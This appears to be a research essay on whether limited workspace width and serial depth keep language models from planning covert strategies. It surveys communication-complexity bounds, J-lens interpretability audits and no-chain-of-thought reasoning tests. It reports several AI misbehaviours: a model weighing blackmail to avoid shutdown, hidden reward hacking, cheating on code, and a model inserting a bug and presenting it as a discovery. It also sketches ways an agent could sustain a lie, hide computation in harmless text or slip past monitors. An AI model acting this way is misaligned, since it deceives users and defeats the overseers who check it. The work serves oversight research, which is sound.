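An agent can save more bits by ignoring differences between situations that hardly affect its success. Psychologists study this under the name of policy compression. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure its complexity by the mutual information between situations and actions:

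I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [ π(a|s) / P(a) ]

P(s) is how often each situation occurs, and P(a) is how often the agent takes each action overall. An agent that does the same thing everywhere has a complexity of zero. If everything the agent knows about the situation reaches its actions through a workspace W, the data processing inequality gives

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;W) ≤ C

so the complexity of a policy is the smallest capacity with which a model could carry it out.

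The best policy for a given capacity has the form

π(a|s) ∝ exp[ β Q(s,a) + ln P(a) ]

where Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s. With ample capacity, β is large and the agent picks whatever pays best in each situation. As capacity shrinks, β falls and the agent relies increasingly on the actions it takes most often anyway.

As an example of a covert strategy, suppose an agent faces 64 equally likely situations, each with its own ideal action that earns a reward of 1. Staying quiet earns 0.95 in 60 of them. The other four are inspections, where staying quiet earns 0 but a standard excuse earns 0.95.

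| Policy | Bits per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ideal action in every situation | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| quiet, with the excuse during inspections | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| always quiet | 0 | 0.89 |

The middle policy earns 95 per cent of the maximum reward with less than 6 per cent of the bits. If one of the quiet situations turned out to be an emergency that needed its own response, adding that response would raise the information needed only from 0.34 to 0.45 bits.

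These figures are averages, and a single decision can take more. Giving the excuse has a probability of 1 in 16, so it takes 4 bits when it happens. A large total can come from a long plan made up of very simple decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the middle policy uses about 340 bits, but never more than 4 at once. Tishby and Polani likewise find that in a stable environment, information-to-go grows in proportion to how far ahead one looks.

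People compress their policies. Lai and Gershman had 200 volunteers learn which of three keys earned a reward for each of three pictures. The volunteers favoured keys that they also used for other pictures, and this bias grew under time pressure, as the theory predicts. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) describes another way to reduce the information a policy needs, which is to consider only a few actions. In a task with six situations that each have a different best action, the full policy takes 2.58 bits, but an agent that considers only two actions uses at most 1 bit.

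Policy complexity doesn't measure the work of finding a good action. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves takes at most 5 bits, but finding the right one may require comparing many lines of play. Similarly, the agent in the example has to recognise an inspection before it can use its excuse. Low complexity therefore shows that carrying out a policy takes little information, but it doesn't show that a model could have invented the policy within a small workspace.

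### Where a limit could still bite

NEED is most plausible for inventing a new strategy. The strategy would have to combine many variables that the model has no ready-made concepts for, and each choice would have to depend on all the others, so that the model could not make the choices one at a time. There would also have to be no slightly worse version that took, say, a tenth of the bits, because the model could use that instead. The list experiments suggest that such combinations would be hard for Claude, because only about six unrelated words stayed in its J-space at once.

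Keeping up a lie is not usually a problem of this kind. Suppose an agent has told its user that a power cut on Tuesday destroyed the backups, when the agent had deleted them itself. On Friday the user asks whether the power cut affected the mail server too. To answer, the agent needs the question, its earlier claim and perhaps the truth, and attention can retrieve the last two from the transcript. It may not need the truth, because continuing a story consistently is close to ordinary text prediction, which mostly still works when researchers empty the J-space. If the agent had told twenty earlier lies, it could check its answer against them one at a time.

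The lie is harder to maintain if another copy of the model has to explain the lost backups without having seen the first conversation, because it must come up with the same excuse independently. With eight equally plausible excuses, two copies that choose at random agree only one time in eight. Identifying the first copy's excuse takes 3 bits, which would fit easily into any workspace, but the second copy has no way to get them. An overseer could use this by questioning copies separately, although a model that usually gives the same excuse would often pass.

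Adapting to several adversaries at once comes closer to what NEED requires. Suppose ten employees have become suspicious and talk to one another. If the agent answers them one at a time, it needs only what it has told the current person and what that person knows. But a single message to all ten must not contradict anything that any of them has heard from the others. Ten people make 90 ordered pairs of speaker and listener. If the listener in each pair might have heard any of 16 versions of events, which takes 4 bits to record, a complete record takes 90 × 4 = 360 bits, slightly more than the workspace estimate. The record consists entirely of who told what to whom, and Dawlah and colleagues found very little information of that kind in the J-space.

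The agent can avoid keeping track of who has heard what by telling everyone the same story from the start. The story will suit some listeners less well than a tailored one, but it takes far fewer bits, and listeners won't expose it by comparing notes. Similarly, *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) reports experiments in which an artificial agent restricted to a limited number of bits changes its behaviour and avoids risky actions that would take more bits to execute. A small workspace may therefore lead a model to choose a simpler covert strategy instead of giving up on covert strategies altogether.

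### What audits with the J-lens found

So far, the argument has been about what a model could do. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of hidden strategy in models that were behaving badly or had an opportunity to. Nanda assessed each of these audits in his commentary.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. As the model read about the affair, its J-space contained "leverage" and "scandal". When it read the shutdown announcement, the words included "threat" and "survival", and just before its reply they included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". Nanda sees no good alternative explanation for such words, but they don't establish that the model had a plan. In 180 unmodified runs of this test, it never attempted blackmail, so a word like "leverage" may only mean that the model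 had noticed the option.

The readouts also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as a test. When the researchers removed a set of such concepts from its J-space, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda cautions that the intervention may simply have made the model less likely to write words like "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects that part of the effect is real.

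Another audit examined a model with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained it to believe that the programs scoring its answers during training have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words of the J-lens readout, even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the older logit lens did not show them in either case where the J-lens did.

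This objective was in the weights, like the ethical disposition Haiku 4.5 acquired in training, and a trace of it entered the workspace each time the model began to answer. Nanda was very impressed that the J-lens found the two words, because many researchers had taken a while to discover the objective. But he warns that narrow training can make a model think about its training topic all the time, so a goal that arose naturally might be harder to notice.

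The third model is the one whose readouts contained "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary prompts. It had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and this had spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, including a request for a program that checks credit card numbers. They made the response begin with "I" and read the J-space at that word. The model's J-space also contained "fake" and "fraud", while a comparison model's contained "code" and "request". The words related to deception already appeared when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating. Practice at cheating strengthened them, and later safety training only partly removed them. The J-lens showed no sign of the problem on prompts unrelated to code. Nanda was less impressed by this result because he suspects that this type of misalignment is easy to detect anyway.

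In tests of Opus 4.6, the J-lens also picked up deception before it was apparent in the text. After failing to find a bug in a program, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. Nanda regards this and three similar cases as circumstantial evidence that such monitoring could work, but expects many false alarms.

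The J-lens would return single words even for a long, detailed plan, so these signs, all single words, do not show that the strategies have short descriptions.

### Detection may benefit more than prevention

The capacity limit prevents a strategy only if the workspace is too small for it, but an overseer can detect a strategy if some recognisable part of it passes through the workspace. A 10-bit pointer to a familiar fraud would fit easily, so the limit would not stop the fraud, but an overseer might still see "fraud" in the workspace. Detection therefore depends on ROUTE and on the quality of the lens, and can work even if NEED is false.

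A small workspace helps an overseer because a few dozen concepts at each position are easier to check than everything else in the residual stream. Reading them takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. But ten words at each of 14 layers still come to 140,000 words for a 1,000-token response. Nanda suggests having another language model search the top words.

Models also seem to have trouble keeping a concept out of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. A word beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" did in 82 per cent. A model hiding its own strategy might do better, because the instruction in this test named the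 concept, which makes it harder to suppress. Still, the result suggests that a model cannot avoid leaving traces in its J-space just by deciding to.

Interpreting the traces is harder, because a list of words does not show whether the model is being vigilant or deceptive. "Fake" appeared in two cases of vigilance, when Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test and when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and apparently recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 was being deceptive by inventing a bug.

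False alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a covert strategy, a monitor that flags 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of harmless ones would flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones in a million transcripts. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Nobody has measured these rates for the J-lens. Nanda considers the J-lens more useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them, and would like more data on its reliability.

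An experiment with automated auditors shows that details can matter a lot. Gurnee and colleagues had a language model investigate six cases using different tools, including one that describes activations in whole sentences. The J-lens did about as well as this tool in four cases. In a case of cheating for reward, the J-lens scored 4.5 and the sentence tool scored 10.0. One question in that case was whether the audited model had noticed that its answer achieved a hidden goal. The J-lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor judged too ambiguous to answer it. The sentence tool had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers had used its output to decide which answers counted as correct.

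Simple strategies also leave the fewest traces. A strategy that depends only on whether anyone is watching might show up as one relevant word at a few positions, while a new and complicated scheme would fill the workspace with unusual content for much longer. So the plans that are easiest to detect are largely the ones that a capacity limit might prevent. Monitoring can also detect simple plans that fit into the workspace, but only if developers don't train models against the readings. Rewarding a model when the lens shows nothing suspicious could favour strategies that the lens cannot read over harmless ones.

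## Communication bounds: what limited width provably prevents

To show that a strategy exceeds the workspace, an overseer would have to rule out every shorter description of it. For a few tasks, mathematicians can similarly prove how many bits must reach the place where the answer appears, however the network encodes them. The proofs come from communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds a different part of it.

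Suppose Alice and Bob each have a string of 1,000 binary digits, and Bob has to say whether the two strings are identical. If Alice can send only 999 bits, she has 2⁹⁹⁹ possible messages for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so at least two different strings lead to the same message. If Bob holds one of those two, he cannot tell which one Alice has, so she needs to send 1,000 bits. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) uses this example to derive that, in its set-up, a single attention layer needs a precision of at least m/2 bits per number to compare two m-digit strings.

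Some other questions about the same records require little communication. If Bob only has to say whether the records contain an even number of ones in total, one bit from Alice is enough.

### Attention as a message

*Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) explains how researchers turn such results into limits on transformers. They divide the text among imaginary people and show that these people could reproduce the output of a small attention layer by exchanging a few bits. They then pick a task that provably requires the people to exchange many bits. A small layer cannot do this task, because if it could, the people could reproduce its output and solve the task with fewer bits than the proven minimum.

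*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies this method to function composition, looking up one fact and using it to look up another. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the professions, and Xavier has to answer. All three know the question, but Faye and Grace cannot talk to each other.

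Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to send enough information for him to find anyone's. With n possible professions for each of n people, that takes n log₂ n bits.

An attention layer gives Faye much less room. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which is a weighted sum divided by the total weight, and both can be split by owner:

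y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the weighted sum of the value vectors in Faye's part of the text, and F′ is the sum of their weights. The other letters stand for the same quantities in Grace's and Xavier's parts. However long Faye's list is, Xavier needs only F and F′ from her for each head. F has d numbers and F′ is one number, so with H heads and p bits per number, Faye sends H(d+1)p bits.

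Peng and colleagues conclude that a single layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(d+1)p < n log₂ n

They also prove that when the lists are random, the layer errs with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d+1)p is the shortfall in bits. A layer that can carry half the required bits therefore errs at least one time in six. This lower bound on the error rate never exceeds one in three.

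A single lookup can cause the same difficulty. In "Where was Einstein born?", the last token is a question mark, so a single layer that answers there would have to find the name and the birthplace in the same step. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) found that one small layer is enough when the last token specifies which item to look up, but that a small transformer needs two layers when that information comes at the start of the text.

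Storing more digits in each number does not remove the limit either. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved for two tasks that even in a layer with unlimited precision, the size of either its vectors or its final processing network must grow as a power of the input length.

### The bound for a current model

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 96 attention heads and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, each value vector in its full-attention layers has 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number,

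H(d+1)p = 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits

The bound begins to apply at n ≈ 14,350, where n log₂ n passes this figure.

| People on each list (n) | Bits in Faye's list | Wrong answers from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 192,800 | no guaranteed minimum |
| 20,000 | 285,800 | at least 10% |
| 30,000 | 446,200 | at least 18% |
| 100,000 | 1,661,000 | at least 29% |

Two lists of 14,350 ten-token sentences would take up 287,000 tokens, which fits in K3's context. If the program keeps the sums F and F′ at 32 bits, the threshold rises to about 26,900. In the theorem, d is called the embedding dimension, but in the proof it is the length of each head's output. Using K3's hidden size of 7,168 instead would give a threshold of about 575,000.

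The theorem doesn't show that K3 fails at such questions, because it covers only one attention layer and K3 has 24 full-attention layers. With two layers, the first can bring "Helen" to the position of "John", and the second can use "Helen" to find her profession. Each step only has to deliver one item, about 14 bits. The single layer needed almost 200,000 bits because Faye had to answer before anyone could tell her what to look for.

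The same calculation applies to the workspace. If Faye's information had to pass through a workspace with a capacity of 332 bits, as estimated from J-lens counts, a single step would start to fail at n = 57. But with a second step, Xavier would need only one item at a time, which takes about 6 bits.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds a similar reduction in a task closer to planning. Depth-first search follows a path until it ends, then backs up and tries the next branch. To choose the next branch among N places, a single attention layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to the output position, while with two layers, on the order of N log N bits each is enough. For 1,000 places, ignoring constant factors, that is a million bits for the single layer and about 10,000 for each of the two.

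The latest version of Kimi, K3.1 Pro, needs a separate analysis. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse attention, which reads only selected tokens. Faye cannot always tell which of her tokens will be selected without knowing about the other tokens.

### Which tasks need width

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, asked which tasks require a wide attention layer. In one task, called sparse averaging, each position names q positions in the text, and the network must output the average of the values stored there. They proved that a single head with m dimensions and p bits per number cannot do this accurately unless m × p is at least on the order of q.

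The proof uses set disjointness. Alice and Bob each tick some items on a list of q, and they want to know whether they ticked any of the same items. In the worst case they have to exchange q bits, even if they take turns sending messages. To solve this by averaging, Bob enters 1 for each item he ticked and −1 for each item he didn't. Alice includes Bob's entry in the average for every item she ticked, and a dummy entry of −1 for every other item. The average is −1 if they have no item in common and higher otherwise. Alice only has to send Bob the head's query, which has m × p bits, so m × p must be at least q.

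Sanford and colleagues also compared finding pairs with finding triples in a list of N numbers. A single attention head with three dimensions can decide, for each number, whether it and some number on the list add up to a multiple of M. Deciding whether it and two numbers on the list do so requires H × m × p to grow almost in proportion to N if the model has only one layer. Attention compares tokens two at a time, which makes a condition on three tokens harder to check.

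Hints about position make triples much easier to find. If the other two numbers are always adjacent, two layers with three dimensions suffice, because the first can add neighbours and the second can look for a matching pair. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that without such hints, even several layers cannot find triples efficiently. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* still treats this as a conjecture in 2026.

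### How the bounds weaken with depth

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit for Transformers with several layers that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, each using the result of the one before. The prompt presents the tables in reverse order, starting with the longest, which the model needs last, and ends with a further input for the later lookups. Each token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model must process the longest table without information about which entry the question will require.

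For a prompt of n tokens, a model with L layers cannot always complete this chain if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L)

With L + 1 layers, the chain requires Hdp to grow only as a power of log n, so one extra layer replaces a large amount of width.

The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. For heads of the size used in K3, Hdp is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608. The prompt must then have at least this many tokens before the theorem excludes anything:

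| Layers | Prompt length |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁸⁵ |
| 2 | about 10¹³⁵⁵ |
| 3 | about 10²¹⁶⁸³ |

For 24 layers, the required prompt length is a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. Much of the bound's weakness comes from the method of proof. For one layer, the simpler argument of Peng and colleagues applies once the list reaches 14,350 people. Real models may well fail on far shorter prompts than the theorem requires, though nobody has proved at what length.

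Later work extends these results to hybrid models, which combine full attention with linear-attention layers that use less compute and keep a running summary of fixed size. K3 is a hybrid model with 69 such linear layers. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, proved that for a chain of two lookups, a small model with one full-attention layer fails on long enough prompts even if 4,096 linear layers follow it, while three full-attention layers suffice. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, showed that a single block of the type used in K3 can compose two functions over n items only if its capacity grows at least as fast as the square root of n. K3 has many such blocks, so this bound does not limit the whole model.

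Some bounds weaken much more slowly with depth. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) proves one for the task of finding two points that link to each other in a network of n points. The product of dimensions, precision, heads and layers must be at least on the order of n, so doubling the layers only halves the required width. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) proves the same bound for finding triangles. In these proofs, n tokens describe about n² possible links, so each token has to convey about n bits. A token of ordinary text conveys at most about 17 bits, so the results do not carry over directly to a prompt.

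The limits are also stricter for models without full attention. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies state-space models, which carry forward only a fixed-size summary. For a chain a few steps longer than the number of layers, the required message size falls roughly with the cube of the depth. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no fixed number of small state-space layers can look up an arbitrary earlier item when the request comes last. In their experiments, models with up to four such layers failed to learn the task with only 64 items.

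A stronger limit for deep transformers may be hard to prove. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, note that almost all known techniques for proving width limits rely on communication complexity. Chen and colleagues' proof works only because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, and they show that a similar result for models that attend in both directions would lead to a breakthrough in the theory of circuits.

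One result holds at any fixed depth, but only for an idealised class of transformers that researchers use to study which skills carry over to longer texts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, for a text of 2N tokens, the second half plus C log N bits about the first half are enough to compute everything the model does in the second half. C depends on the model but not on N. A model in this class therefore cannot check whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are identical. The proof requires attention patterns that depend on position in regular ways, and nobody has shown that deployed models satisfy this condition.

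### What kind of strategy the theorems could exclude

Most of these theorems show only that the network fails on some input. Peng and colleagues do give an average error rate, but for lists filled in at random, and real information about a company has a great deal of structure. For example, if each of 14,350 people worked in one of eight departments, Faye's list would take at most 43,050 bits instead of 198,000, and a single layer of K3 would be well below the limit.

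Many of the proofs also require an exact answer. If Alice and Bob can agree on random checks in advance, they need only 30 bits to check whether their records match, with about a one-in-a-billion chance of error, which is low enough for most covert strategies.

Each party in these proofs knows the network's weights and can do unlimited computation on its own part of the text. A fraud that the model learned in training therefore requires no communication. Only information that the model first encounters in its context counts towards the limit.

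The number of bits a task needs does not depend on its purpose. An agent that has to trace which administrator is responsible for each of 30,000 accounts faces the same limit whether it wants to send a reminder or find somebody to blame for missing files. If an engineer narrowed the network until it could not do this secretly, it also could not do it silently for an honest purpose. In both cases the agent could get around the limit by writing down intermediate results.

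These theorems exclude only strategies that depend on a large amount of new, irregular information with no good approximation, and that require the answer at one token, before the model could work through the parts separately. For a model with dozens of layers, the proven bounds exclude such strategies only at sizes that no prompt could reach.

Finding triples might be an exception if the conjecture of Sanford and colleagues is true. Suppose any three employees can unlock a system if their secret numbers add up to a multiple of M, and an agent has the numbers of all 100,000 employees. The agent might be unable to tell in one forward pass whether a particular employee belongs to such a trio. But at each token it could pick a different colleague as the second member and search only for the third, which is the pair problem that a single small head can solve. It could in principle test 1,000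 colleagues this way while writing a harmless 1,000-token report.

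## Serial depth: a limit on steps instead of bits

The agent in the last example can test 1,000 colleagues while it writes a report because no test depends on the result of another. If each test depended on the one before, the extra tokens would help little, and the agent would have to write down its intermediate answers. Researchers have calculated ceilings on the number of consecutive steps real models can perform without doing so, but nobody has proved a useful ceiling on the workspace in bits.

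### Why attention does not add steps

Suppose a model with 100 layers finishes the first part of a calculation in layer 40 at the 200th token. Attention makes the result available at every later token, but only from layer 41 upwards. If the second part takes another 40 layers, its result is available only from layer 81, which leaves 20 layers, too few for a third part of the same length. Waiting for more tokens does not help, because layers 1 to 80 cannot read the second result at any position.

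A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes far more computation than a single token, but its longest chain is still 100 layers. The key-value cache gives the model a very large memory without lengthening this chain.

Information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the sampled token, which enters at the bottom of the network and passes through all 100 layers again. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

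A chain of 1,000 dependent steps, each one layer long, would have to pass through the text at least nine times, so the model could not do the whole calculation without writing anything. But nine tokens carry at most 155 bits, so an overseer might not have much to read. The model could write a single number or name each time and leave out the reasoning in between.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that ablation hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance in mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps. Writing out the steps leaves fewer of them for each forward pass and fewer intermediate results for the workspace to hold. The experiments cannot separate these two effects, so the result is consistent with either a limit on steps or a limit on bits.

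### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, express the limit as a number by counting elementary operations. They do not count layers because it is unclear what a layer is. Normalisation, for example, could be its own layer or part of another.

They treat the network as a circuit, in which numbers travel along wires into gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven gates but has a depth of 3. Four gates add the numbers in pairs, two add those sums, and one adds the last two. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

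Many circuits can compute the same function, and a wasteful one would exaggerate the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use the shallowest circuit that computes the network f with weights θ:

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this condition, even a very long calculation would count as shallow, because a huge table could list the right output for every possible input.

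They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, including the input and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between such points. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass over the longest text it accepts, no matter how many reasoning tokens it writes.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function provides an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

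| Model | Depth for a text of T tokens | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

For the largest model, doubling the text length adds only 20 steps. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, text length accounts for 340 of the 11,662 steps.

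They also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with about as many active weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so designers can add weights without adding layers.

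Unlike the workspace estimates, these bounds hold for every input and every way of encoding a plan. But a step in these bounds may be as small as a single addition, and nobody knows how many such steps one step of planning takes.

Complexity theory offers some indirect evidence about planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent whose actions change its situation with known probabilities. An ordinary computer can find the best plan reasonably fast. But if a widely believed conjecture is true, no circuit of reasonable size can do so in general when its depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Like the width bounds, the result concerns the hardest cases, and an agent may need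 only an approximate plan.

Counting steps instead of bits makes most of the original argument easier to defend. ROUTE no longer depends on the J-space, because every silent computation must pass through the layers. The calculated bounds replace SIZE, and the cache offers no way around them. The weights still offer one, because training can use an enormous number of steps to develop a strategy that the model later carries out in a few. NEED becomes the claim that a dangerous strategy takes more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, and that claim remains unproven.

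### Which outputs count as readable

The depth of a model depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave much of that decision to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

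- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every value it can take had a meaning in that material.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat it as another kind of data, such as a code for the model's own activations.

Training also must not send gradients, the values used to adjust a network's weights, from later computation back through the output. That would treat a word as a set of adjustable numbers and could make it lose its ordinary meaning. A developer can check all these conditions before training a model.

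Sheffield and colleagues also let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Under this rule, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 in the table. Because a depth figure depends on the rules used, it is useful mainly for comparing models under the same rules. The researchers suggest that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

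For an ordinary transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 numbers and about a million tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the width raises it to 9,300, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 17,800.

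Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models wider or added experts. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Across open models, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, so a model with 16 times as many active weights is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and this relation holds, depth will rise by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years.

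Not every serial step matters equally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeats a normalisation procedure in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 steps. Each run of the procedure handles just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contribute to a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of serial depth. Kimi K3 is also unusually deep because of its linear-attention layers, which they find somewhat concerning.

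The measure also leaves out several things that affect how much a model can hide. Written reasoning still counts as readable even if training gradually turns it into gibberish. *NEST* (2026) found that models concealing their reasoning within ordinary text were limited by the combined load of reasoning and concealment, not by the channel's capacity. A developer can also train a model to do several written steps in a single forward pass, which hides more reasoning without making the network deeper.

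Serial depth also doesn't measure the amount of parallel computation. A thousand agents that exchange activations instead of text may have little more serial depth than one agent that feeds its activations back to itself, but together they can do far more hidden computation. For such groups, Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total computation the agents perform without exchanging readable text.

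### What models do without writing

The J-lens gives a rough estimate of how many reasoning steps fit into a forward pass. In the sum that Opus 4.5 worked out silently, 42 appeared about eight layers after 21, with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. If readable J-space content covers about 54 layers, as in Sonnet 4.5, and each step takes eight, about seven steps fit. This estimate is based on only one sum, and other operations may take fewer layers.

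A more direct approach is to make models answer immediately. The simplest test uses two-hop questions, like those in the J-space swaps. Early results were mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had learned in training without writing out their reasoning. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have memorised the combination. They could succeed when one of the facts was real.

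Newer models do better with real facts. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper on depth, asked questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop and 34 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 managed 31 and 7 per cent. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

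OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a large step up from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani compared the two on questions chosen to show Astra's limits. Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra did well on some and badly on others.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, all without written reasoning:

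| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| School mathematics problems | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 15% |

The low scores on sudoku and KenKen are consistent with a limit on steps. Solving these puzzles often means trying a number, hitting a contradiction and going back, so each attempt depends on the last. Ten lookups in a row also depend on one another, but each is simple.

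The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This was difficult because Astra scored 98 per cent or more on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and the suite contained too few long tasks. They fitted a curve to the 31 sets with short answers and got a horizon of 150 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. When they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes.

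*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. It notes that this agrees with UK AISI's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. One commenter objected to the imaginary tasks, because nothing in the data shows that Astra would fail every task longer than two hours. The lower end of the range is therefore better supported than the upper end.

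A task that takes a person half an hour may involve few dependent steps. People do one thing at a time, while a model can work on many parts of a problem in parallel and recall facts that a person would have to derive. Reliability also matters for covert planning, because a single mistake can expose the plan. The estimated horizon was 19 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about a minute and a half at 80%.

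Meaningless text can also help. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77 to nearly 90 per cent. The numbers contain no reasoning for an overseer to read. They give the model more positions where it can calculate in parallel, but the longest chain of layers stays the same. A model could use the tokens of a harmless report in a similar way.

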